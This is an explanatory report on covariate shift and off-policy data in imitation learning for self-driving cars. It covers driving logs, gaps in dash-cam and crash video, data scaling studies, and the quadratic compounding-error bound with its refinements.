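# Covariate shift and off-policy data in imitation learning for driving

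## How a car learns to drive from recordings

Imitation learning builds a controller from examples. Engineers record people driving and train a program to do what those people did, rather than writing rules for every situation they can think of. The program is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these until the network's outputs match the recorded actions. The trained program is called the policy, and it turns what the car senses into steering, speed or a planned path. The expert is the source of the correct actions, usually a human driver but sometimes a planning program with better information than the policy has.

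Learning to drive from recordings goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 system, and is still ordinary practice. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) credit the method with making good use of data early in training, but list three structural weaknesses. It depends heavily on expert driving data, which is expensive to collect; rare dangerous events hardly appear in the data; and the trained policy may run into situations that are missing from the experts' drives. This last weakness, called covariate shift, is the subject of this report.

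### The driving log

The training data comes from a driving log, a record of a car's sensor readings and control positions during a trip. The log holds time-stamped camera frames, the steering-wheel angle, the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals, the speed and the car's position from satellite navigation. comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance equipment, released an early public log with *Learning a Driving Simulator* (2016). It contains 7.25 hours of driving in one car, with about 520,000 frames from a windscreen camera recording 20 frames a second, as well as speed, steering angle, satellite position and other readings.

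Newer logs are bigger but look much the same. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 781 trips by 173 drivers. A device on the windscreen films the road at 20 frames a second, the car's internal data network delivers speed, steering and pedal readings 100 times a second, and the satellite receiver reports a position 10 to 20 times a second. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) has 10 camera images a second, with steering and pedal readings 100 times a second.

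Time stamps are used to match each steering angle to the right picture. A car at 72 km/h covers ten metres in half a second, so an angle paired with a frame from half a second earlier was recorded ten metres further along the road. The comma.ai engineers interpolated between neighbouring readings. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes a log from 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. The company matched each moment to the nearest camera frame within 20 milliseconds and reduced the data to 10 samples a second.

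A log also has to record who was driving. Yaak separates the instructors' driving from the learners', because a network that copies its data will copy a learner's jerky steering as readily as an instructor's smooth steering. In the BATON recordings, an assistance system had control for 49% of the time the cars were moving, and those stretches do not show what a human would have done.

### Copying the driver

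Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats driving as supervised learning, in which a program gets inputs paired with the right answers and learns to predict the answers. To train a program to sort photographs, a person usually has to label each one with a word such as "cat", but a driving log already contains the answers. Each input is a camera frame, and the answer is how the driver was steering, accelerating and braking at that moment. An hour of driving recorded at 20 frames a second yields 72,000 such pairs.

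Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, break the procedure into a few steps: collect demonstrations, choose the form of the network, choose a loss, then adjust the parameters to make the loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the expert's actions. For steering, with squared error and a log of $N$ frames, it is

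$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\bigr)^2$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th camera frame, $a_i$ is the steering angle that the human held at that moment, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the angle that the network gives for the frame. If the driver held the wheel at 4 degrees to the left and the network gives 6, the frame adds 4 to the sum. A miss of half a degree adds only 0.25. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that bring $L$ down.

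This method has many variants. Some networks output a probability for each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the human took. The target can also be a path instead of a steering angle, since the log also records where the car went next. At a junction, the same picture can go with a left or a right turn, so some systems add a command such as "turn left" to the input. But *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which trains driving policies from fixed recordings, describes the central supervised formulation as unchanged since the early systems, despite the growth in networks and sensors.

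The sum in the formula runs only over the frames in the log. A situation that no recorded driver got into adds no term, so training does not penalize the network for a wrong answer there.

### Each action changes the next input

A program that sorts photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. Supervised learning usually assumes, as statistics does, that examples are independent of one another and all come from the same source. If a program does well on examples held back from training, its builders therefore expect it to do about as well in use. Driving breaks this assumption because the policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

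Suppose a network is steering a car along the middle of its lane on a straight road. The network receives a camera frame and outputs a steering angle slightly too far to the right, an error that a passenger would not notice. The car moves a little to the right of the centre.

The next frame comes from the new position, with the right-hand line nearer and the left-hand line farther away. The log has plenty of frames like this one, because people wander in their lanes too, so the network may well steer back. Suppose instead it outputs another steering angle that is slightly off.

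Now the car is close to the line and points towards it. The log has few frames from this position, and many of them may come from lane changes, in which the driver meant to cross the line. The network therefore has little data to steer by, and some of it is misleading. If the network steers wrongly again, the next frame shows the view with two wheels over the line, and the one after that shows the hard shoulder, for which the log has almost no data. The road was ordinary throughout, and each frame resulted from the action before it.

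### States and how often they occur

The *state* is the situation at one moment. Gammelli and colleagues define it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how a system will evolve. For a car in a city, they suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough, and that the engine and tyres can be left out. In traffic, the state also includes the road and other road users. The policy receives only the part of the state that the sensors detect, so a policy that relies on a forward camera can't see a car in the blind spot.

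The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when a given driver or policy is in control. It can be estimated by letting the policy drive many times, recording which states occur at each decision, and averaging over all $T$ decisions in a run, where $T$ is called the horizon. An attentive driver on a motorway has a state distribution with nearly all its weight close to the middle of a lane. A drowsy driver or a network on the same motorway has a different distribution.

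Behavioural cloning makes the average error small over the expert's state distribution, but a passenger needs it to be small over the policy's own. Ross and colleagues treat these as separate goals and explain why the second is harder. Nobody can calculate the policy's state distribution in advance because it depends on how the car and the road respond, so the only way to find it is to let the policy drive.

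*Covariate shift* is the general term for a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). In the strict sense, the correct action for each input stays the same. This is true of the drifting car. When it is near the right-hand line and heading outwards, it should steer left, regardless of who steered it there. Only the frequency of that view changes between training and use.

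### On-policy and off-policy data

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues distinguish the behaviour policy, which acts and so generates the data, from the target policy, which training is meant to improve. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. The textbook lists human demonstrators among the possible sources of off-policy data.

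In driving, the human is the behaviour policy and the network is the target policy. Recorded human driving is off-policy data for the network because the network's actions did not lead to the recorded states. This is true no matter how good the driver was or how many hours were recorded. A log of another automated system would be off-policy for the same reason.

The term "off-policy" is borrowed from reinforcement learning, where off-policy methods learn from rewards, whereas behavioural cloning has only the expert's actions to learn from. Even with rewards, the data must be varied. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, is guaranteed to find the best actions only if the behaviour policy keeps trying every action in every state. Recordings of human driving lack this variety because drivers avoid actions such as steering at a crash barrier.

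*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from comma.ai, uses "off-policy learning" to mean supervised learning on recorded expert driving. In on-policy learning, the training examples come from the policy's own interaction with its environment. The researchers use a simulator as the environment because they consider on-policy learning on real roads too costly to be practical.

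A driving policy can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded frames, and engineers compare its outputs with what the human did. The outputs don't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, called a rollout, the policy drives on the road or in simulation, and its actions determine what it receives next. The two kinds of test can give very different results. The policy that Goff and colleagues trained only on recordings came closest to the human paths in the open-loop comparison, but it passed only 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of whether it would settle into a good position in its lane.

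### Shift from the policy and shift from outside

The drifting car is an example of a shift that the policy itself causes. It could happen even on the same road, in the same weather and at the same hour as the recordings. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this feedback-driven covariate shift and credit Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, with first observing it in imitation learning.

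Inputs can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy's errors. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) sorts these causes into season, weather, time of day, type of scene and the other road users present. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) measured the effect of a new city by removing all the Pittsburgh scenes, 7,840 of 85,109, from a training set and comparing the resulting networks with ones trained on the full set. On Pittsburgh scenes, two camera-based designs lost about 11 points on a driving score out of 100. In the other cities the difference stayed below one point, so the smaller size of the training set is unlikely to explain the loss. The networks were planning from recorded scenes, so their own errors could not change their inputs, and the loss came from the unfamiliar city alone.

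A move to a new city can involve more than covariate shift. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner only on data from Boston. The planner's average distance from the recorded human path rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Unlike in Boston, traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so the different traffic rule may explain some of the increase, along with the unfamiliar images.

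Giving the wheel back to a careful human separates the two sources of shift. The drifting car returns to the middle of its lane and the camera records familiar views again, but snow stays on the road whoever drives. The two can also compound, since a network that steers worse in snow will leave the middle of the lane sooner. They call for different data. Recordings from Pittsburgh would help the network drive there, but more hours of careful driving on the old roads would add very few frames from the edge of the lane. The discussion from here on is about the shift that the policy causes by its own errors.

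### The argument in steps

1. The recordings cover the states that human drivers visit, roughly in proportion to how often they visit them.
2. The policy errs. Even in well-covered states its output will sometimes differ from what the expert would do.
3. On the road an error moves the car, and some errors lead to states that human drivers seldom or never visit.
4. In those states the data do not constrain the policy's output. The loss has no terms there, so a low loss is compatible with good steering and with bad steering.
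5. Further errors are therefore more likely there, they can take the car still farther from the recorded states, and so errors can grow in the course of a run.

Errors can compound, but they don't always. In the worst case given by Ross and colleagues, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions. But a network may steer sensibly in a state absent from its training data, and human drivers sometimes get into bad positions and recover, which adds a few of the missing states to the recordings. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on several benchmarks that researchers had considered tests of compounding error. How fast errors grow on a real road depends on how far a typical error moves the car and how much data the recordings contain from the places where it ends up.

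## What driving logs and dash-cam video leave out

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,000 hours of driving that NVIDIA recorded in over ten countries. The car keeps its lane in 91.8% of the data, turns in 5.2% and changes lanes in 3%. About 84% of the data was recorded in daylight and 5% in snow or ice. Recording more winter trips would add snow, but it would not add the situations described below, because careful drivers avoid them on every road and in every season.

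### Positions off the centre of the lane

Psychologists who test how medicines affect driving measure how much a car wanders in its lane, using the standard deviation of its sideways position. *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) combined nine studies in which 182 people drove about 100 km on public highways at 95 km/h. The standard deviation averaged 19.6 cm without alcohol and 22.1 cm with a blood alcohol level at or just under 0.5 g/L.

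Take 0.2 m as a round figure and consider a car 1 m from the centre of its lane. The German motorway lanes that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied in *Research on Vehicle Trajectory Deviation Characteristics on Freeways* are 3.5 or 3.75 m wide, and a standard car is 1.8 m wide, so at 1 m the side of the car is just over the line. That offset is five standard deviations. If offsets followed a normal distribution, the chance of being at least that far out, on either side, would be about $5.7\times10^{-7}$. For a log of 72 hours at ten frames a second (72 hours is what NVIDIA had collected for its lane-following system of 2016), the expected number of such frames is

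$$72\times3600\times10\times5.7\times10^{-7}\approx 2{,}592{,}000\times5.7\times10^{-7}\approx1.5$$

The real number will be different, for several reasons.

Drivers differ in how much they wander. In the pooled analysis, drivers' individual figures had a standard deviation of 4.3 cm, so a driver at 25 cm is not unusual. For that driver, 1 m is only four standard deviations, and 72 hours of driving would yield about 160 frames with an offset of at least 1 m. If one driver in ten wandered that much and the rest stayed at 20 cm, the log would contain about 18 such frames, 16 of them from the drivers who wandered more. Mixing drivers therefore gives more extreme offsets than a single normal curve.

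Drivers also don't aim for the centre. Jongen and colleagues measured the spread around each driver's own average position over 5 km stretches, not around the lane centre. Dai and colleagues followed 110,000 vehicles in drone video of straight motorway sections and found that drivers favour one side of the lane. In the inner and outside lanes they keep towards the edge of the carriageway, and in the middle lane of three they keep left, away from the lorries on their right. A driver who usually sits 0.3 m left of centre has to move 3.5 standard deviations from that position to be 1 m left of centre, which would give about 600 such frames in 72 hours. Being 1 m right of centre takes 6.5 standard deviations, so the expected number of frames is practically zero. A log can therefore contain much less data from one side of the lane than from the other.

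Lane changes matter most, but the drivers in the pooled analysis were told to hold a steady position, and the researchers cut out all overtaking. The drone recordings contain 5,600 complete lane changes in 45,000 km of driving, or one every 8 km. At that rate, 72 hours at 100 km/h would include about 900 lane changes. If each one puts the car more than 1 m from the centre of any lane for two seconds, the log gains 18,000 frames. Unless engineers remove them, these frames far outnumber those from ordinary wandering, and they are misleading examples for a car that has drifted off centre by mistake.

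The frames are also not independent, because a car that is 1 m out will still be about 1 m out a tenth of a second later. This doesn't change the expected number of frames, but it bunches them together. If a typical excursion lasts two seconds, it fills 20 frames, so an average of 1.5 frames per log means that only about one in 13 logs of this length contains an excursion. A network also learns much less from 20 frames of one excursion than from single frames of 20 excursions on different roads.

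A real log may therefore hold thousands of frames from 1 m out, far more than the figure of 1.5. But 1.5 is still too high as a count of useful examples, because the log will contain few separate occasions on which someone strayed that far by accident and steered back.

Driving logs also contain few large heading errors. At 95 km/h, a car pointing 3 degrees to the right of the lane's direction moves sideways at 1.4 m/s. From the centre of a 3.5 m lane, it reaches the line in about 0.6 seconds. Attentive drivers rarely point the car that far from the lane's direction except to change lanes. It is rarer still for the car to be well off-centre and pointing outward, because a driver who has drifted half a metre has usually begun to turn back, and at the furthest point of any drift the car is parallel to the lane. A network that corrects late will be off-centre and pointing outward at the same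 time.

Developers can make up for what driving logs leave out by adding views from a displaced car. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts comma.ai's driver-assistance software openpilot, trains on 103,000 frames of human driving and repeats 70,000 of them as seen from a car shifted up to 1 m to the side and turned a few degrees.

### Near-collisions, speeds and gaps

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) note that real-world recordings consist mostly of safe driving by experts, because safety and traffic rules limit what a driver may try. Collisions and departures from the road are badly underrepresented. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), many safety-critical interactions are "vanishingly rare in human driving logs".

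A useful training example needs to show both a dangerous situation and the action that got the car out of it, such as hard braking with the wheel held straight. Good drivers prevent most of these situations. Someone who sees a van double-parked 100 metres ahead moves over early, so the log has no frame in which the van is 15 metres away and the car is still heading for it. A network that fails to detect the van will reach that position with no recorded example of how to avoid the collision.

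*CriticalScenes* (2026) offers some evidence that training on the dangerous scenes missing from driving logs can greatly reduce collisions, if the planner is able to use them. Its data consists of generated, photorealistic scenes with a risk of collision. After training on these scenes, the planner SparseDrive collided in 28.2% of runs in NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash test, down from 52.7%. The trained version could also choose among 27 basic path shapes instead of 18, but the additional shapes can't explain the improvement, because without the new data they raised the collision rate to 57.0%. A second planner, UniAD, hardly benefited, with its collision rate falling from 66.7% to 65.2%.

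Speed errors, like steering errors, take a policy outside the recorded range. In the drone recordings, cars on motorways with two lanes each way mostly drove at 90 to 150 km/h. Suppose a policy slows to 60 km/h on an empty motorway because it misreads a shadow. The log has few motorway frames at that speed, and most of those probably come from traffic jams or roadworks, where the driver had a reason to stay slow.

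Logs may also lack the right action for a car that is too close to the one in front. A two-second gap at 120 km/h is 67 metres. If a policy brakes late and ends up 20 metres behind a lorry, the closest matches in the log are likely to come from drivers who habitually follow that closely. Their recorded action is to hold their speed, but the policy needs to drop back.

### What would have happened otherwise

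A driving log records only the action the driver took at each moment and what happened next. Suppose a lorry signals to join the motorway and the recorded driver eases off to let it in. The log shows how the lorry moved after the car made room. It doesn't show whether the lorry would have waited or pushed in anyway if the driver had kept going, which matters when a learned policy does keep going.

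Replaying a log doesn't show how other road users would react if the car drove differently. An engineer can put the policy's car on a different path in a simulator, but a replayed lorry follows its recorded track and may drive through the car. In the Waymo report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested policies among both replayed road users and simulated ones that could react. The simulated road users had learned by imitation, so their reactions to a car behaving oddly depended on what odd behaviour the recordings included. World models trained on ordinary driving have the same gap in their training data and tend to show a safe outcome even for a dangerous manoeuvre.

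How people select recordings can distort a log further. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee et al., 2024) studies data in which every action is the expert's but the states appear in different proportions than they would with the expert in control. The paper is not about driving, but the causes it considers, such as biased collection and incomplete runs, also occur in driving data. Waymo's team, for example, cut its drives into 30-second segments and filtered them for interest and variety. Such filtering can raise the share of difficult scenes, but it can't add situations that no driver encountered.

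### Dash-cam and web video

Millions of private cars have dash cams, and Xu and colleagues list crowd-sourced vehicles among the main sources of real-world training data. Dash-cam video covers more roads than any company's test fleet. It mostly shows normal driving, so it has the same gaps described above, and it also lacks several things that a driving log contains.

The most obvious loss is the driver's action. A dash-cam file has no steering angle and no pedal positions, so a program has to work out from the pictures how the car moved. The classical method goes as follows:

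1. The program picks out fixed details, such as the corner of a sign, and finds them again in the next frame.
2. From the way they shift across the picture, it calculates how far the camera turned and in which direction it travelled.
3. It sets the scale from a length that it knows or assumes, often the height of the camera above the road. A single camera can't supply this, because a small scene passed slowly looks the same as a large scene passed quickly.
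4. It joins these small movements into a path and, if the policy needs steering angles, computes them from the curvature of the path.

In the simplest model of a car, the angle of the front wheels is $\delta=\arctan(L/R)$, where $L$ is the distance between the axles and $R$ is the radius of the curve. If $L$ is 2.7 m and $R$ is 500 m, the angle is 0.31 degrees. Converting a curve into a steering-wheel angle requires both $L$ and the gearing between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and the dash-cam file contains neither. Developers can avoid part of this problem by training the policy to output a path instead of a steering angle. They can also use a neural network to estimate the path from video frames, as Yang and colleagues do with an inverse dynamics model.

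Not knowing the camera's calibration (its lens, height and direction) adds errors. If the program assumes that the camera is 1.2 m above the road but it is at 1.5 m, all distances come out a fifth too short, and 100 km/h is computed as 80 km/h. If the camera points half a degree to one side and the program assumes it points straight ahead, the computed path is off by 44 cm after 50 m, or about two seconds of driving at 95 km/h. That is more than twice the standard deviation of a sober driver's position in the lane, so the error in the label can be larger than the correction the network is supposed to learn.

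The scene can also cause errors in actions inferred from video. A stationary car can appear to roll backwards if a moving lorry beside it fills half the camera's view. A loss of speed might come from braking, lifting off the accelerator or a hill. The effect of a pedal also appears in the video some time after the driver's foot moves, so inferred actions tend to be late.

Even good estimates of a driver's path from video contain some error. Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch between the path recovered from a video and the intended path, using 540 samples from Waymo's public data. The mismatch was 0.86 when their model generated the video from the driver's real path, and 0.58 when they used the real footage of what happened next. No generator was involved in the real footage, so the 0.58 must come from estimating the path from video.

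A forward camera also leaves out what the driver saw in the mirrors. Two clips can show the same clear road ahead, but the driver changes lanes in one and waits in the other because a motorcycle is alongside. Without side and rear views, the network can't distinguish the two situations. Naumann and colleagues compared one forward camera with three cameras facing forward, left and right. With 512 hours of training data, the extra cameras made almost no difference to lane keeping, but they reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%. They measured the error open-loop, and none of the cameras faced backwards.

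Recent work often uses web video to teach a model how traffic scenes look and move, and gets the actions from other data. ReSim learned from 4 million 4.9-second clips of web driving video from the OpenDV collection. It also used 85,000 real clips and 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA, all with the car's path recorded. To plan, the model generates a video of the next few seconds, and an inverse dynamics model turns it into a path. On NAVSIM, a planning benchmark built on recorded scenes, this method scored 2.6 points higher than an end-to-end planner trained with ordinary supervised learning. NAVSIM keeps the car close to what human drivers did, so the result doesn't show whether the policy could recover from its own mistakes.

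Bursuc, Zablocki and Cord (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained video generators with between 1 million and 9 billion parameters on up to 5,500 hours of driving. Larger models kept reaching lower error on held-out video. This result concerns video prediction, and the researchers did not use it to measure driving.

Driving models can also learn from other people's cars. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the movements of road users around Waymo's vehicles, excluding the Waymo vehicles themselves, and then tested how well the models predicted the Waymo vehicles' movements. Ten miles of observed driving helped about as much as two to three miles recorded by Waymo's own drivers. Waymo's vehicles observed the other road users with a full set of sensors, however, so a mile observed by dash cam is probably less useful.

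### Crash compilations

The many crash compilations on video sites have a basic flaw as training data for behavioural cloning, even though they seem to offer the states that careful logs lack. The driver's recorded action led to the crash, so a network that copied it would learn to brake too late. Often the car carrying the camera isn't involved in the crash at all. The clip usually ends at the impact or shortly after, and no frame shows the steering that would have avoided it.

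Near misses are more useful than crashes because the driver avoided the collision. Someone still has to judge whether the swerve was skilful or lucky, and the actions inferred from the video are least reliable when the picture shakes. The danger also tends to come from another road user. People share clips because something dramatic happened, so the clips are unlikely to show a small steering correction from half a metre off the lane centre, which a drifting policy needs far more often than an emergency swerve.

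Examples of bad driving are more useful when the policy doesn't copy them. Yang and colleagues had some of the simulated cars in their CARLA clips pick steering and speed at random. They used these clips to teach the video model what follows from a bad action, not to teach a policy how to steer. A separate network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other offences, scored the generated videos.

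### Whether more data closes the gap

A larger log captures more rare situations. Under the assumptions of the lane-offset calculation, 72 hours yield 1.5 frames at 1 m from the centre, while the 447,000 hours in Waymo's study would yield about 9,200. These frames would still make up only one in 1.7 million, however, and the training loss is an average over all frames. Experiments are needed to show whether the larger count helps even though the share is unchanged. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by the carmaker Li Auto and Chinese research institutes that predates those from Waymo and NVIDIA.

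| Study | Driving data | Input to the network | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | up to about 30,000 hours | cameras and laser scanner | error falls steadily | safety and comfort gains slow down early |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | camera | error keeps falling, ever more slowly | no gain beyond 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | positions of road users, road lines, traffic lights | error falls as computing grows | failures fall as computing grows |

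In the NVIDIA study, open-loop error was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced it from 0.936 to 0.912 m. The researchers estimated that reducing it by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000, or 31 years of nonstop driving, and they noted that their estimates tend to be optimistic. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result, so the smaller network's size accounted for part of the slowdown in improvement.

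Naumann and colleagues tested the policies in closed loop in two simulated highway scenes with little traffic and measured how far they drove before leaving the drivable area. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h, even though the largest log was 32 times bigger. Training with altered images to make the simulator's pictures less unfamiliar did not increase the distance, and neither did enlarging the planning part of the network. The researchers attributed the failure partly to covariate shift, but they tested only two scenes, and the simulator's imperfect pictures may still have contributed.

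Zheng and colleagues found that open-loop error was proportional to $X^{-0.188}$, where $X$ is the number of recorded examples, so ten times the data reduces the error by about 35%. In 100 closed-loop scenes rebuilt from recordings, the scores for following the route and making progress kept rising with more data. The scores for safety and comfort rose quickly, then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, or very roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. As the researchers acknowledge, the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different conditions, so the curves are not strictly comparable.

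Waymo's results are the best evidence for the other side. Baniodeh and colleagues increased the network size and the amount of data together, with about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the training examples for every tenfold increase in computing. The number of failed closed-loop runs fell as computing grew. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared networks of different designs. That can't be the whole explanation, since Zheng and Naumann and their colleagues found the mismatch when they kept the design the same and varied the amount of data.

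Differences between the tests may explain more. Waymo's network received the road as lines with exact coordinates. When the car is 1 m out of place, those coordinates shift by 1 m, whereas a camera network gets an image unlike those it was trained on. Waymo's policy also sampled 128 possible plans at every step and chose one close to the others, which should filter out odd actions. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so a car that left the road after 36 seconds would have passed. Because the dataset and the network grew together, the study doesn't show how much the data alone contributed.

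*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found a limit in a smaller experiment. It trained policies by behavioural cloning on growing numbers of scenes and tested them closed-loop on new ones. Collisions and departures from the road became less frequent, but their rates approached a plateau after about 20,000 training scenes.

On this evidence, adding more ordinary driving data helps at first, but camera-based policies benefit less and less when they drive in closed loop, where their own errors affect what they see next. The kind of data added also makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues chose two rare manoeuvres involving side roads that their network handled badly. When they doubled the number of examples while keeping the total amount of data fixed, the open-loop error on those manoeuvres fell by 9.7 to 16.9%. With four times as many examples, it fell by 22.8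 to 32.9%. Xu and colleagues argue for selecting data this way in general, and propose ranking scenes by their danger, the network's uncertainty about them and their difference from the existing data. However, ranking can only select from recorded scenes, and accidental drifts followed by a good recovery are scarce in any log.

Adding artificial examples gets around that limit, but they can also stop providing new information. *SimScale* (2025) kept the set of real recordings fixed and added increasing amounts of simulated driving based on them. When the training target was always to return to the human driver's recorded path, the gains levelled off early, and performance sometimes fell as flaws in the simulated images accumulated. The policies kept improving for longer when the targets came from a planning program, which could choose other paths.

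## Why small steering errors grow once the network drives

Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) along a straight motorway. Its steering is slightly off, so it follows an arc with a radius of 5 km instead of a straight line. An arc of radius $R$ leaves the straight line by about $s^2/2R$ over a distance $s$. After five seconds the car has covered 150 m and is off its line by

$$\frac{150^2}{2\times5000}=\frac{22{,}500}{10{,}000}=2.25\text{ m}$$

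The steering error that causes this drift is tiny. For a car with axles 2.7 m apart and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the front wheels are off by 0.03 degrees and the steering wheel by less than half a degree. The car's sideways offset grows with the square of the time, from 9 cm after one second to 36 cm after two. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane reaches the lane line after about three seconds.

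A policy with the same bias may also have learned to steer back towards the centre. Suppose it adds the curvature of an arc of 1 km radius for every metre it is off centre, and straightens up early enough not to weave. At 0.2 m the correction cancels the bias, and the car settles there. Sober drivers also wander about that far, so the recordings contain plenty of frames from this position.

A network can also respond to an offset by steering further from the centre. It might learn this from lane changes, in which a driver who is off centre keeps moving away. If the policy steers outward as strongly as the previous one steered back, a car that starts 10 cm off centre and parallel to the lane is 0.86 m off after three seconds and 5.7 m off after five. By then the offset is growing by a factor of 2.6 every second.

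The outcome therefore depends less on the size of the steering error than on how the policy responds once the car is off course. Mathematical results on compounding error differ widely, largely because they rest on different assumptions about that response.

### The quadratic bound

The best-known result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and Ross and colleagues restated it a year later. It limits how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do, and it uses these quantities:

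- $T$ is the horizon, the number of decisions in one run.
- Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. For example, the cost could be 1 for every tenth of a second that the car spends outside its lane, and 0 otherwise.
- $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run when the policy $\pi$ drives, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same for the expert $\pi^*$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state drawn from the expert's state distribution. An open-loop test on enough recordings would measure it.

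The bound is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

An informal proof starts with the first mistake in a run. If the expert and the policy start from the same state and meet the same chance events, such as gusts of wind, their runs are identical as long as the policy chooses the expert's actions. The policy therefore makes its first mistake in a state that the expert would also have reached. The chance that this happens at decision $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the policy's error rate on the expert's states at that decision. Since $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$, they add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. Before the first mistake, the policy and the expert incur the same cost. From the mistake onwards, the policy's cost is at most 1 at each remaining decision, and there are at most $T$ of these. The expected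 extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon\times T$.

For one minute of driving at ten decisions a second, $T$ is 600. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, or one wrong decision in 10,000, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.06 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 36. Out of 100 such runs, at most about six contain a mistake. If a mistake can lead to as many as 600 wrong decisions in a run, the average over all 100 runs is at most 36. If each mistake affected only one decision, the average would be 0.06.

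A value of 36 requires all the mistakes to happen at the start. If a mistake is equally likely at every decision, the first one comes halfway through on average, and the limit drops to about 18. It still grows with the square of $T$, so doubling the length of the run multiplies it by four. The bound stops being useful once $T\varepsilon$ reaches 1, because the total cost cannot exceed $T$. At this error rate, that happens after 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes.

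This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to work from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes over a sequence of length $T$ is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

With the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$ this comes to 17.3. The formula fits a sequence built from two symbols, in which one wrong symbol makes all the later ones wrong until a second error flips them back. The nearest equivalent on the road is a missed motorway exit, which leaves the car on the wrong road for the rest of the run. Drifting half a metre in a lane is different, because a competent driver can correct it.

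### Roads that forgive mistakes

Ross and colleagues use a constant, $u$, to describe how forgiving a task is. It is the most that one wrong decision by the policy can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over and drives to the end of the run. On a wide road with a hard shoulder, the expert might be back in the lane within two seconds, so $u$ would be about 20 at ten decisions a second. On a mountain road without a barrier, the expert may have no way to recover, so $u$ can be close to $T$.

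With this constant, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon'$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the policy's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. To see why, start with a run that the expert drives from beginning to end. Then let the policy make the first decision, then the first two, and so on until it makes all $T$. Each of these $T$ changes affects the cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert at the decision it has just taken over, and then it adds at most $u$. With $u=20$ and $\varepsilon'=0.0001$, the extra cost over a minute is at most 1.2, compared with 36 under the first bound.

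A cloned policy can still be unsafe on a road where an expert could easily correct its errors, because $\varepsilon'$ can be far higher than $\varepsilon$. For example, $u$ is small on the 5 km arc because an expert could easily correct the car's drift at any moment, but no expert takes over, and the car crosses the line. Measuring $\varepsilon'$ requires the expert's action in each state that the policy reached. The DAgger algorithm, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, collects these expert actions as training data.

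### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues asked when behavioural cloning can avoid quadratic growth without further help from the expert. They assumed unlimited data, so that any remaining error comes from the policy's limitations, and divided imitation problems into three regimes.

In the easy regime, some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Enough data then brings $\varepsilon$, and therefore $T^2\varepsilon$, down to zero. Spencer and colleagues recommend collecting as much data as possible and using a network flexible enough to represent the expert. They found that the common benchmarks for imitation learning fall in this regime, which explains why plain behavioural cloning did so well on them.

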